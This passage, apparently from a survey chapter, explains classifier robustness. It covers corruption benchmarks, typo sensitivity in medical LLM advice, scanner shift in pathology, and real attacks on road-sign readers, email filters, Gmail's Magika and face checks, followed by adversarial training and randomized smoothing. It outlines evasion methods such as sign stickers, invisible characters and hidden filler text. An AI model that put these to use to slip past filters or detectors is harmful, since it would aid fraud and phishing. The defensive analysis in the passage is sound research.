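ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged photographs. On undamaged ones it made only 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%). Most of the progress in those years was therefore on clean images. ResNet-50 also improved more on some kinds of damage than on others, scoring 57 for changes in brightness but 89 for the kind of blur that frosted glass produces.

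Models have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a mean corruption error of 19.6 for the DINOv3 model. The model's error rate on clean photographs was 11.6%, about 27% of AlexNet's, so by this measure the improvement over AlexNet is greater on damaged images than on clean ones. DINOv3 is also a far larger network than ResNet-50 and takes in images at higher resolution, so comparing the two does not isolate any single cause of the improvement.

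Part of the improvement may come from familiarity. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets collected from the web already contain many blurred and compressed pictures. They designed six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture out of tiles that are themselves other pictures. One large network classified 99.8% of the clean images correctly, but averaged 57% on the distorted ones and 25% when stickers covered parts of the picture. These distortions are drastic, though, and people struggle with them too. The best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, which is hard to explain by familiarity.

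How bad an altered image looks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine fairly small open models on questions about pictures with 133 kinds and degrees of alteration. A severe change in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy by one point or less. The worst alteration lowered each model's accuracy by between 26 and 34 points, and enlarging the picture was among the most harmful. A routine software update that resizes images differently could therefore reduce accuracy more than a dirty lens.

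*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a noise test on GLM-5.3, a large Chinese language model with added image input. Random noise of up to about 0.1 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, did not measurably change its accuracy on exam questions with pictures. Noise of 0.25 lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and noise of 0.5 lowered it by 9.4. Such questions may understate the effect, because the models that Saxena and colleagues tested on them lost only 7 to 17 points when given no picture.

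### Typos and tone in patients' messages

Text can also change by accident, and in medicine this can affect what care a patient gets. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied four language models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which specialises in medicine. They used 61 cancer cases with patients' questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases where the patient's gender mattered medically. They altered each message in nine ways without changing the clinical facts.

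For each version, the models had to advise whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether to visit a clinician, and whether to get a resource such as a lab test. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining difference, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

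| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Under most of the changes, the models were more likely to alter their advice about visiting a clinician for women than for men, and more likely to tell women wrongly that they need not go. With extra spaces in the message, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice about managing at home often varied more for men, but women were still more likely to get the harmful error. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender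 the model predicted.

In a separate test with 1,333 cases, some presented as conversations, seven of the changes reduced the models' diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

Tone might be a legitimate clue, since a doctor could reasonably infer something from an anxious or dramatic message, but tone cannot explain the effect of capital letters or extra spaces. *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (MIT News) also reports follow-up work by the researchers in which the same changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy.

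Some of the study's measured changes could be mistakes by the smaller Llama model, which wrote some of the altered messages and classified the advice in every answer. Clinicians' judgements were available for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit ones. All four models are also several generations old, so the sizes of the effects may well be different today. A hospital would need to run this kind of test on its own model to find out.

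### Scanners, hospitals and distribution shift

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides, which scanners turn into digital images. The colours in these images vary with the laboratory's staining and the scanner used. In one set of images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from one hospital is noticeably more purple than the same type of tissue from another.

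Classifiers respond to these differences. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, tested general-purpose pathology models on images from several scanners and found that the scanner still affected the results. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) described two other studies. One tested 20 models on data from 34 medical centres and found persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences. The other scanned identical slides on different devices. The models ranked the slides about equally well on each device, but the same score could mean different things on different devices.

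That second result matters because most classifiers act on a threshold. Suppose a classifier flags every slide that scores above 0.5, and a new scanner raises all scores by 0.1. Diseased slides still score higher than healthy ones, so a measure based on ranking does not change. But every healthy slide that used to score between 0.4 and 0.5 is now a false positive.

Rescanning a slide changes one input. The tissue is the same, so any change in the output must come from the equipment. Moving a classifier to a new hospital is a distribution shift, because the whole population of inputs differs from the test population. The scanner may be part of the difference, but so may the patients' ages, the mix of diseases and the way doctors choose whom to test. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that comparing unrelated groups of patients mixes the effects of biology and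 equipment, which is why researchers prefer paired scans.

A population can shift without a change to any individual image. If a classifier catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, half of its alarms are correct in a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, but only about 8% are correct in a screening programme where 1% do. Making the classifier less sensitive to colour or noise would not help, but the programme could choose a different threshold. Staff have a reasonable chance of noticing a population shift because it changes the overall share of alarms, whereas a typo that flips the advice to one patient barely affects that share.

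### When accidents and attacks find the same weakness

Accidental changes and attacks expose the same weaknesses when few changes are possible. A photograph can be shifted by up to nine pixels in at most a few hundred ways. An attacker who could try them all would change DINOv2's label for 15.8% of photographs, about four times as many as a random shift does. If the attacker can adjust every pixel value separately, there are vastly more combinations, and the gap between chosen and random changes is far wider, as it was for Szegedy and colleagues' digit network. Doing well under random changes therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will withstand attack, but one that often fails under ordinary shifts will certainly fail against an attacker who chooses the shift.

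Accidental and deliberate failures can also share a cause. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites research reporting that image models pick up traces of how a picture was taken and processed, and that these traces can outweigh its content. If one hospital treats sicker patients, the colour cast of its scanner will help to predict disease, and training will reward a network for using it. The network may then fail at another hospital, and an attacker could exploit the same clue by adding the colour cast to an image.

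Defences against deliberate attacks protect only partly against ordinary changes to an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network with a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which attackers had already found a way around, and found that it still made the network's answers considerably more stable under ordinary changes. But *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example of a failure in an AI model whose image component had been hardened against attack. The model described a picture as a table with a vase of flowers under mild frosted-glass blur, but as a window with a reflection of a person under the strongest blur. A single example cannot show how common this is, but the failure is not surprising, since hardening usually covers tiny changes to each pixel and heavy blur goes far beyond them.

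Average accuracy conceals both kinds of weakness. An ordinary test presents each input once, so it cannot show whether a shift or an attack would change the answer. Average accuracy can miss such changes even when altered inputs are tested too, because answers that go from right to wrong can cancel out those that go from wrong to right. Small groups also have little effect on an average. *Your ML model passed every test* (Pandey, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a model with 94% accuracy overall and 61% on the customers who matter most to the business. If those customers supply 5% of the inputs, accuracy on everyone else is almost 96%, so the group lowers the average by less than two percentage points.

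The patient messages are a real case of errors cancelling out. Gourabathina and colleagues found that altering the messages did not change overall accuracy on the cancer and Reddit cases, even though the models wrongly reduced care more often. A needless appointment and a missed illness each count as one error, so accuracy stays the same if missed illnesses rise and needless appointments fall by the same number.

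## Attacks on classifiers in real use

Researchers usually attack a classifier on its own, submitting an altered input and counting the attack as a success if the label is wrong. In a deployed product, the classifier is one part of a larger system, and an attacker wants a result beyond the wrong label, such as a payment or an email that reaches its victim. An attack that works in the laboratory may fail against the product, or may take more effort than another way of getting the same result.

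### Road signs

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier they had trained on American road signs then labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers knew the classifier's parameters, and no carmaker had installed it.

Some attacks also work on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial car, although the researchers did not know its settings. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. A Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer Mobileye camera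 did not make the mistake in the researchers' limited tests.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands to find out how widely such attacks work. They tried to hide signs from the cars using Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and two later methods, SIB and FTE. The cars' software was secret, so the researchers designed the stickers on two public sign detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They then drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

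One car could read both kinds of sign and the others could read only one, which made five combinations of car and sign. Each attack had two versions, so there were ten tests per method, and the researchers ran each test three times.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar detectors in the original paper | Successful tests on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
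| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The method with the best published record failed completely. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. A sticker is therefore unlikely to fool cars in general, but it can reliably fool a particular model, and an attacker can find that model by testing the sticker on a few rental cars.

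Wang and colleagues think the failures may be partly due to many cars keeping detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the car had ten independent chances to detect the sign, an attack that hides it 90% of the time at each chance would succeed overall only 35% of the time, and one that works half the time would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Real chances are not independent, because successive video frames look alike. But when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of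 the detector.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The detectors in the cars may have been too different from the public ones.

The same feature makes it easier to fool a car with a fake sign, because the car has to detect the fake only once. An attack with a 10% chance of success on each of ten independent tries would work 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the four cars, so their low success rate applies only to hiding real signs.

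### Medical images

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in 2019 that medicine was a likely target because so much money depends on diagnoses. They attacked classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and skin cancer in close-up photographs of moles. An attacker who knew a classifier's parameters could cause it to misclassify practically every image by making changes too small to see.

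The argument that some doctors would have a motive to fool classifiers rests on how American doctors bill. Insurers often pay for each procedure and ask for evidence that the patient needed it, and some doctors already exaggerate diagnoses to be paid more. If an insurer used a classifier to check the images sent with claims, a dishonest clinic could alter a picture of a harmless mole until the classifier labelled it cancer, and then bill for removing it. The picture would still look like an ordinary photograph to an auditor.

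There seems to be no publicly documented case of this kind of fraud. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris observe that health institutions do not yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks, and that criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. They add that changing a patient's record is much easier than breaking in and altering a scan without anyone noticing.

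That last point applies to an outsider, whereas Finlayson and colleagues were worried about the clinic that takes the picture. But the clinic could also do something easier and send in a photograph of another patient's real cancer. A classifier that resisted every small change would still correctly classify that photograph as cancer. To catch the fraud, the insurer would have to check for reused images or examine some of the patients.

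### Email, malware and identity checks

Attacks on email filters are much better documented. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that offered business loans. The senders put invisible characters inside words such as "funding". Readers saw nothing unusual, but a filter might no longer recognise the word. On 8 February 2026, Microsoft's search for these characters matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the campaign later peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day. The campaign used the trick heavily for about three months.

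The trick did not help much against Microsoft's filters. Over 99% of the messages set off checks that did not depend on detecting the characters, such as those on the sender's reputation and the links. The invisible characters also made the campaign easier to detect, because legitimate email almost never contains them. The main exceptions were emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which had caused false positives in an early version of the search. These are Microsoft's figures for its own product, and other filters may have done worse.

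A second campaign used almost the same attack that Lowd and Meek tested on spam filters two decades earlier. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April 2026 that contained hidden, harmless text. The recipient saw an offer of expiring reward points, while the filter also processed stories and notes full of words such as "puppy" and "book". Cisco Talos, a security research group, saw the use of hidden text rise between March 2024 and July 2025. Barracuda sells email filters, so it benefits if the threat looks serious. It does not say how many of the emails reached an inbox.

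Attackers use similarly simple methods on phishing websites. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the logs of a commercial detector that checks websites for imitations of known brands. In July 2022 the detector could not classify 9,174 pages with confidence and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these and stopped when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the others were just unlike anything in the training data. The 100 pages had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or no logo. Attackers can make all of these changes without computing gradients, although the researchers concede that they can't prove nobody computed them.

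This result also calls for caution because the researchers looked only at pages on which the detector had low confidence. A good attack makes a classifier confidently wrong, and a page confidently classified as harmless would never have reached the analysts. The most successful attacks would therefore be missing from the sample.

The clearest evidence of attacks on malware classifiers comes from researchers. In a case that Raff and colleagues discuss, outsiders studied Cylance's antivirus product and found text that its classifier treated as a sign of a safe file. Adding this text to malicious files got them past the classifier.

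In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's malware checks with Google's permission, sending files only to themselves. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first does a quick check for known malware. A classifier called Magika then helps to identify the file's type, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. An attacker who fools Magika can therefore get a malicious document sent to the wrong scanner, without having to evade the right one.

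Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers could compute gradients on an exact copy. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and the researchers showed that malware altered this way could get through the whole system. They then developed a more resistant version, which Google has deployed and which depends partly on keeping some details secret. Even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20% of the time.

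The most expensive case involved a government tax office in China that used face recognition to approve invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, criminals obtained $77 million by using AI to animate stolen photographs of other people so that they passed for a live person. The criminals showed the system a convincing copy of the correct face rather than a slightly altered picture of themselves, so this was not an adversarial example in the narrow sense. A classifier hardened against small changes would probably have accepted the copy too.

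### The case that attackers have easier routes

Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers seldom need to be subtle, and that most research on defences studied games with no clear connection to a real security problem. They asked researchers to say what the attacker wants and what the attacker is free to change. If the attacker can reach the goal without causing a labelling error, the classifier may not be the part that most needs protection. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take the sign down.

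Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and that companies deal first with the attacks they see most. They searched a public database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are known to be active.

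Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners needed only 320 queries, but their attack took two people 42 days. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries but finished on day 12, so the second attack would probably be less work for a criminal.

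The argument is strongest where outsiders cannot interact with the classifier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about systems that watch a company's network for intruders, because outsiders cannot see such a system's settings and are not supposed to be able to query it. The paper also repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

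Nasr and colleagues accept that real attackers have rarely used gradients, but in the Gmail test, using an adversarial example was easier than hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner. Hiding such behaviour takes a lot of skilled work, while fooling Magika took only a handful of changes and a published method.

### System design in place of a robust model

If the classifier is only part of a system, the owner may be able to make the system safer without making the classifier more robust. This is attractive because robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues suggest several measures:

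- The owner can restrict who gets to use the classifier, for example by requiring a credit card or a security key.
- Simple rules written by people can back up the classifier's decision.
- Regular retraining can make an attack stop working before it has paid off, although many attacks transfer between models.
- Careful checks of randomly chosen decisions give an estimate of how common attacks are.

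One recommendation for the Chinese tax office is to register people in person and give each a cryptographic key, so that an attacker would need more than stolen facial data to impersonate someone.

Facebook's defence against spam, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The first tries to block automated activity, which also stops attackers from sending thousands of test queries. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than people normally do. Only the fourth classifies the content of a post. A spammer has to get past all four and usually cannot tell which one blocked an attempt. If each layer missed one spam post in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one post in 10,000 would get through. In practice, some posts will be hard for several layers to catch, so the real benefit is smaller.

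Whether an extra component improves security depends on how it is connected to the others. Any of Facebook's layers can stop a post, so each additional layer makes an attack harder. In Gmail, Magika decided which scanner would examine a file, so a mistake by Magika could keep the file from reaching a much better scanner. Gmail had added Magika because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools, but its designers had not built it to withstand attack, and had said so.

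Design measures also do not suit every product. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies in the Cylance case, because anyone can install an antivirus program at home and study it for as long as they like.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues use a simple model to work out when a robust classifier pays for itself. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. The model assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary classifier, while the robust one does as well on attacks as on other inputs. The robust classifier then breaks even if its accuracy is lower by

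z = p·r·A / (1 − p + p·r).

If all mistakes are equally harmful, r is 1 and the formula reduces to z = p·A. If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust classifier is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. The table shows how the result changes when attacks are rarer or do more damage.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary mistake | Largest loss of accuracy worth accepting |
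|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 1% | 100 | 47.7 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.01 points |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.09 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points |

The assumptions favour the robust classifier, since real robust classifiers stop only some attacks. The calculation also leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. They conclude that most companies should not build a robust model yet.

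That conclusion depends heavily on p, which probably nobody knows well. Public databases contain only what victims notice and choose to disclose. Even the OECD incident monitor's entry on the hidden-text campaign, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), relies on what Barracuda decided to publish. Under-reporting does not show that attacks are common, but it makes a short list of incidents weak evidence that they are rare. A company can estimate p by checking a random sample of its own decisions, but it needs a large sample if attacks are rare. If 300 randomly chosen decisions include no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%. To be equally confident that p is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 decisions without an attack.

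The share can also change quickly. The number of emails with invisible characters rose about sixtyfold overnight, far faster than a company could train and test a new classifier. Attackers apparently got the idea from security research. The characters became well known during 2025 as a way to hide instructions to AI models, and by February 2026 criminals were using them on a large scale for a different purpose.

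Attacks are also getting easier. At the time of Lowd and Meek's work, a spammer had to find useful words by guessing or sending test messages. Barracuda notes that generative AI can now write any amount of natural-sounding filler at almost no cost and vary it in every email, so a filter cannot simply match text from earlier emails. Raff and colleagues themselves expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest route as companies close off the others, and they recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

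The harm from a successful attack varies even more than the number of attacks. An extra spam email wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time, so r is close to 1. A fraudulent loan can cost a bank far more than a mistake about an honest customer, who may repay the money or can at least be taken to court. Raff and colleagues therefore make exceptions for banks, governments (whose opponents may include other states), and companies whose models many other businesses build into their own products. Misuse filters on AI models may also warrant an exception, because a single successful attack could do serious harm.

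## Training for robustness and its cost in accuracy

A developer can make a classifier harder to fool by altering inputs to fool it throughout training and teaching it the correct answers for them. This method, called adversarial training, produces the image classifiers that best withstand small changes to their inputs. But these classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images, so a developer has to decide whether attacks are common or harmful enough to justify using one.

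### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights (a network's internal settings) that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead looked for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every example:

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

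Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct category and L for the loss. The change δ can be anything within the perturbation budget ε. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside them is the developer's. The training program finds approximate solutions to both:

1. It takes a small batch of training images and makes a random change within the budget to each.
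2. It holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find changes that raise the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels.
4. It moves on to the next batch and attacks the updated network from scratch, since changes that fooled the earlier version may no longer work.

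The method depends on step 2 finding changes close to the worst ones. To check this, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar. If a much more damaging change exists, gradient methods would have trouble finding it.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Their method also needs a large network, because the boundary between two categories must avoid every permitted altered version of an image as well as the original. Small networks that could learn the task well under ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained with this method.

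### What the training costs

Every step of the attack requires another pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. Robust networks also benefit from being larger and seeing more data. Their best network trained on 300 million different artificial images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself, and reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy.

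Bartoldson and colleagues used the results of hundreds of training runs to predict how robust accuracy would change with more computing power. They expected it to level off near 90%, about what they estimated for people. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Better training methods could reduce the amount of computation needed.

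A human score of 90% is surprising, because adversarial examples are supposed to leave the correct category clear to a person. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team and GPT-4 the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that their network got wrong under attack. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. An attack on a robust network can therefore change an image's category even within a budget of 8/255. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. These figures are rough, because only three people judged the images.

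Developers can save computing power by attacking with a single step during training, but the network may then learn to resist only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, at a budget of 8/255, networks trained with the fast gradient sign method had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed this failure, since it was higher than with any of the three modified one-step methods in the comparison. The best of those methods reached 42.4% robust accuracy, with 79.8% clean accuracy.

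One-step training has since become more reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and they averaged 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using a fairly small network. The only method in the comparison that did better needed several times as much computation.

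Networks trained to resist larger changes also lost more accuracy on ordinary images. With the best one-step method in the 2025 comparison, clean accuracy was 89.0% for networks trained and tested at a budget of 2/255, 85.7% at 4/255 and 79.8% at 8/255.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training does not prove that the resulting classifier is robust. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given input within a stated size limit alters the classifier's output. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain a strong guarantee of this kind for any classifier.

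In randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input and adds different random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and that the runner-up gets at most 1 − p. Then no change with a Euclidean size below

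R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guarantee extends to a distance of about 1.16.

The guarantee works because an attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a small move the new cloud still largely overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible classifier for this purpose has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even with that classifier, a change of size d leaves the leading label with a share of

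Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, a change of 0.5 could reduce the leading label's share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of 1.0 to 63%. At 1.16, the share could fall to 50%, where another label might win. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so developers can apply the method to any classifier without modifying it, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes.

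The guarantee concerns only whether the answer changes, so a wrong answer can have one too. Certified accuracy counts the test images for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet with ResNet-50, which has a clean accuracy of about 76% after ordinary training:

| Guaranteed Euclidean distance | Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy with smoothing | Certified accuracy |
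|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Adding more noise allows a guarantee against larger changes to the image but obscures more of the image. The network also has to be trained on noisy images, or it will often misclassify the noisy copies.

These distances are small for a whole photograph. Within a distance of 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 colour values in a typical photograph by about 8/255 each. If the attacker changes every value equally, a guarantee of 1.16 covers changes of only about 0.003 per value, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image file. Smoothing with this kind of noise therefore gives very little protection against attacks that spread small changes over the whole image.

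Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each guarantee and accepted a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Using fewer copies shortens the distance that can be guaranteed. With σ = 0.5, 100 copies that all get the same label support a guarantee out to a distance of 0.75, while 100,000 support one out to about 1.9.

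Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that standard randomized smoothing still typically needs tens of thousands of noisy copies of each input. Their version replaces most of the sampling with a direct calculation and does not require training on noisy images. It reduced the computation needed for each guarantee nearly tenfold and ran up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

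### How much accuracy robust models lose

Papers on robustness usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but often leave out how well an ordinary model does on the same images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) added this comparison for 186 defended models from the RobustBench ranking. The table shows averages. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories instead of ten.

| Images and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
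|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum change 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing an adversarially trained model with an ordinary model of similar design comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For a company choosing a classifier, the difference in accuracy between the adversarially trained model and the best ordinary model matters more, since the company could use that ordinary model instead.

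The figures for similar designs are also less certain. For about half the robust models, Bunzel found no published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a similar one instead. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models had trained on extra data, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to robustness. Training the same network with and without adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this with three networks on ImageNet and found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points.

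The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. The robust model therefore misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images, almost 13 times the ordinary model's 0.5%.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) produced this model in *MeanSparse* by modifying Bartoldson and colleagues' network without retraining it. They measured the average of each internal signal over the training images. The modified network replaces any signal close to its average with that average. This blocks many of the small variations that an attacker can exploit and leaves larger ones unchanged. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no effect on clean accuracy.

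No higher score at this budget seems to have appeared since. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, and recent papers often use smaller networks. One of these papers, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), still reports a modest loss of clean accuracy and calls this a common trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own attempt to reduce the loss with nine others from the previous five years.

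One explanation for the trade-off, from the theory of fragile features, is that a network loses useful information when it learns to ignore such features. The loss may be larger on CIFAR-100 because telling apart 100 categories requires finer detail. The size of the loss can vary. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points.

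### How many attacks justify a robust model

Raff and colleagues assumed in their break-even formula that a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. Bunzel's figures for robust models' actual accuracy under attack can replace that assumption.

Let c be the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up, b the accuracy it gains on attacked inputs, and r, as before, the relative cost of an error under attack. If a share q of inputs are attacks, the robust model adds c(1 − q) errors on ordinary inputs and avoids b·q errors on attacked ones. The extra errors and the avoided ones balance when

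q = c / (c + r·b).

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, c is 99.5 − 93.6 = 5.9 points. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, b is 75.28 points. When all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice once q exceeds 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%. When an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or roughly one input in 1,300. The table gives the same calculation for the most robust model in each of Bunzel's four groups.

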